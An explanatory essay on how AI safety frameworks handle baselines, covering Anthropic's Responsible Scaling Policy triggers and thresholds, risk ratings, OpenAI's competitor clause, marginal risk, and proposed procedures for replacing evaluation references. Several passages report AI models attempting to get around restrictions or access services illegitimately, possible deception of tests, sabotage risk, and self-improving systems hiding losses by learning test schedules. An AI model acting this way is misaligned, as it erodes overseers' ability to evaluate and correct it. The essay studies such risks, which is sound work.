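How a new model compares with the strongest existing one affects how thoroughly Anthropic tests it. If the model doesn't advance the frontier, the company may leave out expensive studies such as *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. On automated tests of chemical and biological skills, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic used other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still ahead. That may be correct, but several models in a row could each roughly match the strongest one, be tested less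 thoroughly, and together advance the frontier. The fixed threshold limits this only if the remaining tests can show whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) likewise concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Outside reviewers also concentrate on changes. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that 244-page card, the blogger thezvi focused on "the delta" from Opus 4.7 and Mythos because the updates were incremental and coming faster. The previous card was only about five weeks old. A reviewer with so little time has good reason to skip what hasn't changed, but this may leave nobody outside the company comparing the new model with one from two years ago.

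The frontier also moved in September 2026, when Anthropic released a model stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the new model the company's most capable. A later model can therefore be more capable than Mythos 5 without advancing the frontier.

### When a new model needs a fresh assessment

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. A new assessment was due if the model had at least four times the *effective compute* of the earlier one, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and better prompting had accumulated. Effective compute expresses a gain in test performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it.

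Under this rule, small steps accumulated. If each new model was 1.5 times ahead of the one before, the first four would be 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times ahead of the last assessed model, so the fourth would need a full assessment. If each model had been compared only with its immediate predecessor, only the six-month limit would have required one.

Each comprehensive assessment then reset the reference. This was less dangerous than resetting a drift monitor, because the reference determined only *when* to test. The tests compared the model with *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, which stayed the same from one model to the next unless Anthropic revised its policy.

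Anthropic has loosened the schedule before. Its original policy required an evaluation every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one three days late, and that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the required safety buffer, a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. Relaxing a rule after breaking it resembles normalization of deviance. But Anthropic published the lapses and said the short interval encouraged rushed testing, which is plausible.

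Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, replaced the numerical trigger with a judgement. It also introduced *Risk Reports*, which assess all the company's public models every three to six months. The table compares the rules for publicly released models in versions 3.0 and 3.4 (both 2026) with the earlier rule.

| Version | Reference | Trigger | What Anthropic must do |
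|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Last comprehensively assessed model | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Test against the capability thresholds |
| 3.0 | Models in the latest Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" | Publish how the model changes the report's analysis |
| 3.4 | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | "Significantly more capable" | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |

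The change from version 3.0 to version 3.4 can stop small gains from adding up to a difference that requires a published discussion. Suppose that "significantly" means 10 points on a capability scale and that each new model gains 6. Under version 3.0, the second model after a Risk Report would be 12 points ahead of the models in that report, so Anthropic would have to publish a discussion. Under version 3.4, if a system card had analysed the first model's risks, the second would also be compared with the first. It would be only 6 points ahead of that model, so it wouldn't trigger the rule.

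Two things protect against this. A model joins the reference only after a public analysis of its risks, and the regular Risk Reports continue whether or not anything triggers an extra one. Anthropic has also done more than the rule requires. The Opus 5 card describes how the model affects the latest Risk Report, even though the company judged it not more capable overall than Fable 5.

Anthropic has also made a promise that uses one fixed model as its reference. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It said this was because it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the policy's threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. The promise might not cover a small model that overtook Opus 4.5 but was well behind the frontier. A correction to Anthropic's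 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models", to match the original promise.

### Thresholds that depend on a past year

Some thresholds that look absolute also depend on a comparison. For example, version 2.2 assessed a model's help with weapons by comparing what people could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. Anthropic said it wanted to measure risk relative to the world in 2023 to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating. If the reference had been the previous year's resources, each model would have reached the threshold only by adding a lot to what its predecessors already offered.

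Anthropic can still rewrite a threshold. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons referred to AI that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The company revised the threshold in May 2026, and version 3.4 refers to AI that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording covers less damaging weapons but describes the necessary capability differently, so a model could cross one version of the threshold and not the other. A verdict of "below the threshold" from March 2026 therefore has a slightly different meaning from one issued in July.

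The threshold for automated AI research needs a past reference most of all, because it concerns a change in speed. Version 2.2 set it at two years of average progress in one year, using the average for 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate by multiplying three yearly gains:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

The factors are growth in training compute, more efficient algorithms and improvements after training, and together they multiply to 35 times a year. Two years at that rate would be $35^2$, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000 times. The factor of 3 for improvements after training was an informal estimate. If it had been 2, two years' progress would be only about 550 times.

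The reference has to be a fixed earlier rate, because comparing each year only with the one before can miss a doubling in the rate of progress. If progress sped up by 30% every year, it would be 2.2 times as fast after three years, even though no year would be twice as fast as the one before.

Later versions changed what the doubling meant and what it was measured against. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. A model could instead cross the threshold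 by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Using the fastest earlier rate makes a false alarm less likely if progress speeds up for a reason other than AI's help, but it also raises the threshold. If progress averaged 10 points a year and reached 14 in its fastest period, doubling would require 28 points a year instead of 20. The baseline period also no longer has a set end date, so someone has to decide when AI's help became significant. If they choose too late a date, the baseline will include some of the acceleration they are looking for.

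Anthropic also decided that AI that only offsets a slowdown wouldn't cross the threshold. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 without AI tools, but stays at 10 with them. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the existing trend might just continue in this case, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement.

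### One rating in several documents

Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe, stayed in the same category through much of 2026.

| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, corrected to "very low" |
| June | Sonnet 5 | "Very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
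| July | Opus 5 | "Very low" |

The rating for Opus 4.6 comes from an Anthropic report that covered only sabotage by the model, so its scope may differ slightly from that of the others. Anthropic (2026) issued the June correction, which said that the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card hadn't matched the detailed section. Anyone who had compared only the summaries would have seen the reported risk rise and then fall.

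The more important change happened within the category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a similar statement that the risk for Opus 5 was very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. If "very low" covered everything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the risk could rise a hundredfold without changing category.

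Anthropic reportedly rated the misalignment risk of Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low". That wording would be a step up from earlier ratings, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the risk rose. Anthropic might have found new evidence about the model, changed its method, or decided that its earlier ratings were too optimistic. Retesting Opus 5 with the method used for Opus 5.5 would help distinguish these explanations.

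The reasons for a rating can also depend on earlier ratings. The summary of the Opus 5 card starts from Fable 5's "very low" risk rating, adds that Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties, and concludes that its risk is also very low. Anthropic also tested the new model directly. Its monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions, or in rarer cases to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. But the more an assessment relies on resemblance to the last model, the more any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. Anthropic has also used Opus 4.6's continuity with past models as evidence against deception that could undermine its tests, but that kind of evidence gets weaker as the series of models gets longer.

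### OpenAI's thresholds and its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on fixed thresholds. A model that reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability triggers a response, whether it got there in one large step or ten small ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because of how it deals with the level of assurance. The critique also notes that the framework gives hardly any detail about the tests. This matters because, as with METR's change of suite, using different tests can change which models reach a fixed threshold. OpenAI has since published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

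In the 2025 edition OpenAI also reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI, it would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

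Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The public acknowledgement would at least leave a record of the change, but the other conditions still allow the standard to move, because the least careful competitor can determine how far OpenAI's safeguards may fall. If that competitor later weakened its safeguards, OpenAI could in principle adjust again, and it would be comparing against an overall risk that was already higher.

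### The dispute over marginal risk

A release's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what existing models already pose. If criminals can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, another model with the same ability may do little extra harm. Withholding it would deprive honest users of the model and do little to stop criminals. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for deciding on a single release.

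The comparison point rises with every release. Suppose existing models create a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten releases could double the risk to 2% even though each one passed. This is the same problem as bio-creep, except that several companies move the baseline, and no single company can reverse the total increase.

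Judging releases by their marginal risk can also leave nobody responsible for an increase in risk. Two companies might each have a model that would raise the risk from 1% to 3%. If each expects the other to release first, each can calculate that its own release would add almost nothing. Both then release, and the risk rises by 2 points even though both calculations seem correct.

Anthropic itself made the critics' argument in 2023, when the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2023) excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from those models didn't make the same risk from its own models acceptable. By version 2.2, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, because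 Anthropic's additional contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 went further, and Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Anthropic had previously committed to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did, but it now says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

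Anthropic's policy puts conditions on the marginal-risk argument. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits and describe its efforts to alert the public. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must both approve. Risk Reports must also analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, so readers should see an assessment of both marginal and absolute risk, much as Congress sees a weapon's cost growth over both its current and its original baseline. Unlike the weapons law, which sets a limit for each comparison, Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit on total risk.

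Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it does. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about competitors' safeguards to judge this.

A developer could also shelve a finished model, whatever its competitors did, because the model too often strayed outside its authorised tasks. Such a decision would show that competition doesn't make every release inevitable. But outsiders couldn't tell from that decision alone whether the company had applied a fixed standard or compared the model with its predecessor.

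## Proposed procedures for replacing a baseline

A safety framework can specify when to test a new model without specifying how to replace the baseline for those tests. Several research papers from 2026 propose procedures for replacing it, but none of these is established practice, and the two most detailed have no results from a working system to support them.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar calls his scheme for agents that modify themselves *Evidence-Governed Evolution*. It works as follows:

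1. Before any testing, the organisation chooses the measures, the limits and the kind of cases to test on. It decides which measures are goals and which are protected abilities.
2. The agent proposes a change, and the testers freeze that version and draw fresh cases. If anyone uses the results to improve the candidate, the improved version needs new cases.
3. The candidate must beat the incumbent by a set minimum on at least one goal.
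4. On every protected ability, it may lose no more than a set margin against a stored reference version.
5. It must pass fixed checks, for instance on which tools and data it may use. No test score can make up for failing one.
6. It then runs on a small share of the work before it replaces the incumbent.

For each measure, the testers calculate a cautious estimate of the difference:

$$L = \bar{d} - h - U$$

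Here $\bar{d}$ is the average measured difference between the candidate and the version it is compared with, $h$ is a margin for sampling error, and $U$ is an upper estimate of how much the scoring method favours the candidate. To find $U$, the testers score a separate sample with both their usual method, such as an AI judge, and a more trusted one, such as a panel of people.

Suppose a candidate scores 0.2 points below the reference, with $h = 0.3$ and $U = 0.4$. Then $L$ is −0.9, and the candidate passes if the allowed margin is 1 point. If a smaller sample raised $h$ to 0.6, $L$ would be −1.2 and the incumbent would stay. Too little data therefore blocks an update here, whereas in a drift monitor it usually hides a change.

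All the tests share one error budget $\alpha$, such as 5%. If there are $R$ tests for each candidate, each test in round $j$ may use

$$\frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}$$

for sampling error and the same amount for errors in checking the judge. These shares shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than $\alpha$, however many rounds follow. The round number keeps rising after a rejection, so a developer can't get a fresh budget by starting again.

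### Bridge tests

If an organisation using this scheme needs a new reference, Lonkar requires a *bridge test*, which compares the proposed reference directly with the one it would replace. The test needs fresh data and its own share of the error budget. The new reference may be worse than the old one by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance.

The total possible loss then follows by addition. Let $Q(A)$ be the true score of the version now in use, and let $A_0$ to $A_3$ be the original reference and its three replacements. With a margin of 1 point and a tolerance of 0.5 points for each bridge, passing all the tests means that

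$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(A) - Q(A_3) &\ge -1 \\
Q(A_3) - Q(A_2) &\ge -0.5 \\
Q(A_2) - Q(A_1) &\ge -0.5 \\
Q(A_1) - Q(A_0) &\ge -0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

When we add the left-hand sides, every intermediate reference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave $Q(A) - Q(A_0)$. The right-hand sides add up to −2.5. A classifier that started at 92% can't be below 89.5%. In general, with a current margin $\epsilon$ and bridge tolerances $\rho_0, \ldots, \rho_{K-1}$,

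$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) \ge -\left(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k\right)$$

This holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, because all the tests share one error budget. The formula doesn't depend on the number of ordinary updates between bridges, because each update is compared with the same reference.

The addition works only if every bridge test uses the same measure and the same kind of cases. A loss of half a point among last year's patients and another half point among this year's don't add up to a one-point loss for either group. The formula also doesn't limit the number of bridges. An organisation that replaced its reference every month, with a tolerance of 0.5 points per replacement, could lose 6 points a year and stay within the rules, so it needs a limit on the total loss.

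The sum of the tolerances is a worst case, and the actual drift may be smaller. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measured how far a model's internal representations moved over seven rounds of training on new tasks. In the six cases it reports, the final distance from the start was 38% to 75% of what seven unrelated changes of the same size would have produced, because later rounds partly reversed earlier ones. This is a reason to measure the distance from the original directly, as well as adding up the tolerances.

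*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that if every accepted update must show a minimum improvement and the mix of tasks stays the same, the total improvement over the first version is at least the sum of those minimums. But this rule would reject an update that made a system much cheaper to run without changing its accuracy.

### What the simulation tested

Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten candidates in each of several settings. On average, half of the candidates were better than the incumbent and half were worse. When the judge overrated every candidate by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that ignored this bias accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, while the full rule accepted none.

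The full rule also rejected some good candidates when data were scarce. With 5,000 cases for the test and another 5,000 for checking the judge, it accepted 53% to 76% of the good candidates, depending on the judge's bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all. In a further test, the sample for checking the judge was unrepresentative and showed a bias of 0.05 instead of 0.25, and the rule accepted a harmful candidate in every series.

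These results support checking the judge, but they aren't evidence about re-baselining. The simulation never replaced a reference, and none of its candidates damaged a protected ability, so it couldn't have shown baseline creep or its prevention.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Lonkar calculates that reliably passing a candidate that clears its limit by 10 percentage points takes 84,564 cases per measure in the first round and 231,929 in the hundredth. About four-fifths of these cases are used to check the judge, a step that isn't needed for a classifier with known correct answers. Even without that check, his formula requires about 420,000 cases in the first round if the candidate clears its limit by only 1 point.

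Lonkar describes these bounds as conservative and notes that tighter ones exist. If the two versions differ in correctness on 2% of cases, an ordinary paired test could serve the same purpose with roughly 5,000 cases. That test relies on an approximation instead of a strict guarantee, which is probably acceptable for most products.

### A certified region

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a scheme for robots, such as those that move stock in a warehouse or lift patients. Their reference is a region instead of a single measured state, and the distance from it is

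$$\Delta(t) = \inf_{b \in B} \lVert S(t) - b \rVert$$

where $S(t)$ is the system's present state and $B$ is the set of states that the assessors certified. The distance is zero anywhere inside the region, and outside it is the distance to the nearest certified state. If the assessors certified accuracy between 90% and 94%, a robot at 91% has a distance of zero and a robot at 89% is 1 point outside. A wide region therefore leaves room for drift that the measure ignores, here a fall from 94% to 90%. Eide and Holt admit that nobody can calculate the whole distance as one number, so in practice operators would track several partial measures.

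The certificate also covers the environment in which the robot passed its tests. If the robot's own behaviour leaves the region, the operator restricts what it may do, retests it or suspends it. If the environment changes, for example because a quiet warehouse fills with temporary staff, the old baseline no longer applies, even though the robot may be working exactly as before. The robot then needs recertification for the new conditions or a new definition of where it may work, instead of restrictions on what it may do.

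This distinction is useful but may be hard to apply when both change at once. Operators would also have a reason to blame the environment, because that leads to a new baseline rather than immediate restrictions.

### Why the worst score can't be permanent

Eide and Holt start from the idea of setting a robot's permissions by the worst score it has ever recorded, but show that this rule fails over time. A cautious organisation might choose it because a dangerous failure would count even if the average were good, and nobody could relax the standard by forgetting past results. But sensors and graders sometimes produce false readings, and a single falsely low score would restrict the robot permanently. If 1% of weekly scores are falsely low, there is a 93% chance of at least one in five years. Because the permissions could only shrink, the robot would eventually become useless.

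They propose quarantining a very low score until a second one confirms it, or until an investigation rules out a measurement error. If false readings are independent, an immediate repeat would wrongly confirm a false score only 1% of the time. Recertification then replaces the old minimum score, but the raw logs remain unchanged, and any confirmed failure that led to the recertification becomes a compulsory scenario in the next test. For example, a robot that once failed to notice a person kneeling behind a trolley would have to show that it now notices one.

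Restrictions take effect automatically, while wider permissions need human approval, because a rising score might mean only that the robot's tasks have become easier. Eide and Holt also describe how a suspended robot can return to work through supervised trials and an audit. Without a way to return, they argue, operators would try to avoid detection instead of fixing faults.

The recertification steps do not limit how far the region may move in total. Each recertified robot could pass every known failure scenario and still be slightly worse than its predecessor, so the scheme would need something like a bridge test to prevent creep. Eide and Holt have not tested the scheme on real or simulated robots, and they leave others to set the alarm thresholds.

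### Five policies and the same ten updates

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) names three separate policies for dealing with repeated small losses: a fixed reference, a cumulative loss budget and a target for the whole sequence. It tests none of them. The classifier that starts at 92% accuracy and loses 0.4 points with each of ten updates can show how such policies differ. Suppose that measurements have no error, that each candidate is 0.4 points less accurate than the version in use, and that every update also makes the classifier faster, so blocking one means giving up that gain in speed.

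**Predecessor only.** With a limit of 1 point, all ten pass, as they would under aACP-Reset.

**Original only.** With the same limit, the third update fails, as it would under aACP-Baseline, and so does every later attempt.

A two-baseline procedure limits each candidate's loss of accuracy to 1 point against the current version and 2 points against the original. The US rule on weapons costs also sets limits against both a current and an original baseline, but its limits are larger. In this example, five updates pass, lowering accuracy to 90.0%, but the sixth fails because it would bring the total loss to 2.4 points.

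A bridge test limits how far a new reference may score below the one it replaces. Suppose each update scores 0.4 points below the last, and a candidate passes if it is no more than 1 point below the reference. The developers may replace the reference three times, each time with a version no more than 0.5 points below the current one. They can't replace the original with the second update, which is 0.8 points below it, but they can adopt the first, which is 0.4 points below. This allows the third update to pass. Adopting the second and third updates in turn allows the fourth and fifth to pass. The sixth fails because it is 1.2 points below the third and no replacements remain.

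Under **periodic full reassessment**, developers compare each candidate with its predecessor and repeat the original assessment after every fifth update, with a limit of 1 point. The classifier fails at 90.0%, so they return to the second version, at 91.2%. Five more updates take it to 89.2%, and they have to revert again.

| Policy | Largest loss allowed | Final accuracy | Updates blocked or undone | Comparisons |
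|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor only | 10 points in ten updates | 88.0% | 0 | 10 |
| Original only | 1 point | 91.2% | 8 | 10 |
| Two baselines | 2 points | 90.0% | 5 | 20 |
| Bridge tests, at most three | 2.5 points | 90.0% | 5 | 10, plus 3 bridge tests |
| Reassessment every five updates | 1 point after each reassessment, up to 6 before the next | 91.2% | 8 | 10, plus 2 full assessments |

Bridge tests require more work than the number of comparisons suggests. The developers would have to show that a version 0.4 points worse is within a tolerance of 0.5. If the two versions differ in correctness on 2% of cases, as before, an ordinary paired test needs roughly 500,000 cases to show this. A wider tolerance would require fewer cases but allow more loss. The two-baseline rule needs no such test as long as the original still runs, and comparing a candidate with both baselines on the same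 cases only requires running one more system.

The policies also differ when a system improves, since the original-only policy allows later updates to undo the gains. If an early update raised accuracy to 95%, the two-baseline rule would stop the next update from lowering it below 94%. Bridge tests would do the same if the developers made the improved version their reference, which they could easily do because it would pass the bridge test comfortably.

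Periodic reassessment looks poor in the table because users get a worse classifier for several updates before anyone checks. But a full assessment can include tests that are too slow or expensive to repeat for every update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that such tests can be necessary even when every update improves the routine score.

Their construction uses a benchmark with a time limit. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task and wrong on another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A test with a longer time limit would reveal this loss, but comparing the program with the original on the same benchmark would not, because the original scored 0.

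Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a quick test for each update and a longer one from time to time. They leave open how fast hidden losses can grow if the system proposing updates learns the schedule, which is a reason to keep the test dates unpredictable. Longer tests can also miss losses. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports experiments on self-modifying agents in which comparing each version with its parent could miss the loss of a backup safeguard, because the remaining safeguards still prevented the harm.

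### What a reset record should contain

Whatever the policy, someone will eventually replace the reference, and later reviewers need to know what happened. The table shows a record for the second bridge in the example above.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The current reference needs a software library that its supplier will withdraw in March |
| Approver | Head of clinical safety, who had no part in developing the update |
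| Old and new reference | First update (91.6%) and second update (91.2%), both stored with their exact settings |
| Cumulative distance | 0.8 points below the original; 1.0 of the 1.5 points allowed for bridges used |
| Criteria kept or changed | Margin still 1 point; test set, scoring method and patient group unchanged |

A reviewer can use the *reason* to distinguish necessary resets from convenient ones. A reason such as "The last two candidates failed" would be a warning sign. The reviewer can also look for a pattern across several entries that each seem reasonable alone.

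The person who approves a new baseline should be able to refuse it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes this for an AI agent's permissions. An audit counts how often the agent borrows each extra permission and suggests making the frequently used ones permanent, but the agent's owner decides. Frequent use is evidence that the agent needs a permission, but it doesn't show that the agent can safely hold it all the time. Similarly, a changed behaviour can become common without being safe to accept as part of the baseline.

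The entry for the *old and new reference* has to identify complete systems, since an agent's behaviour depends on its prompts and tools as well as its model. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) defines a release baseline as an unchangeable list of the exact revision of every component. If the record listed only "version 2", someone could later edit a prompt, and nobody could then reconstruct what the assessors had tested.

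For the *cumulative distance*, developers should report both the measured difference from the original and the sum of the tolerances used, which are 0.8 and 1.0 points in the example. The measured difference describes the current system, and comparing it with the sum shows how much more loss the rules would permit.

The record should include the *criteria* for accepting a release because they are easy to change unnoticed during a reset. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends writing down the acceptance rule before running the comparison. Otherwise a team could excuse a loss in a release it favours and reject another release for the same loss. The monograph also treats any later change to the threshold as a decision with its own version number. If the threshold and the reference change on the same day, the record should also give the result under the old threshold.

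### When the old baseline no longer fits or no longer runs

The strongest practical objection to keeping an original baseline is that it may stop being a useful comparison. A fraud model from 2019 wasn't trained on today's payment methods, so outperforming it proves little. Lonkar accepts that a reference can become obsolete, and his formula doesn't apply to comparisons between periods with different kinds of cases.

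Running an outdated reference on today's cases can still separate the effects of updates from those of harder cases, just as rerunning an old version can reveal changes in the test environment. The organisation must also decide whether the present score is good enough, which requires an absolute requirement. If the old reference can no longer separate these effects, a new assessment for the new conditions makes more sense than another comparison, as Eide and Holt propose for robots.

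An old baseline may also be impossible to run because the provider has retired the model or the software it needs is no longer available. The best time for a bridge test is therefore before the retirement date, while both versions still work. Developers can also save the original system's answers to a fixed set of questions. Later, they can have the current judge score those answers alongside the new system's answers to the same questions, so that any change in the judge affects both. Anchor items also use fixed outputs, but to test the judge rather than to compare systems. Saving answers works better for systems that give single answers than for agents, whose later actions depend on how the tools and people around them respond.

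If the measuring scale changes too, a conversion may be possible. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a system for measuring computing power whose reference hardware will eventually become obsolete. If every value changes by the same ratio, the operators only need to record the conversion factor. Otherwise, they recalculate the whole table and publish the conversions between the old and new versions. When METR changed its test suite, the values changed by different ratios.

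These steps are impossible if the old system is gone and nobody saved its answers. The developers then can't know the cumulative distance and should record it as "unknown" instead of zero. The new reference needs a full assessment, as if the system were new, because it can no longer rely on a pass against the lost baseline.
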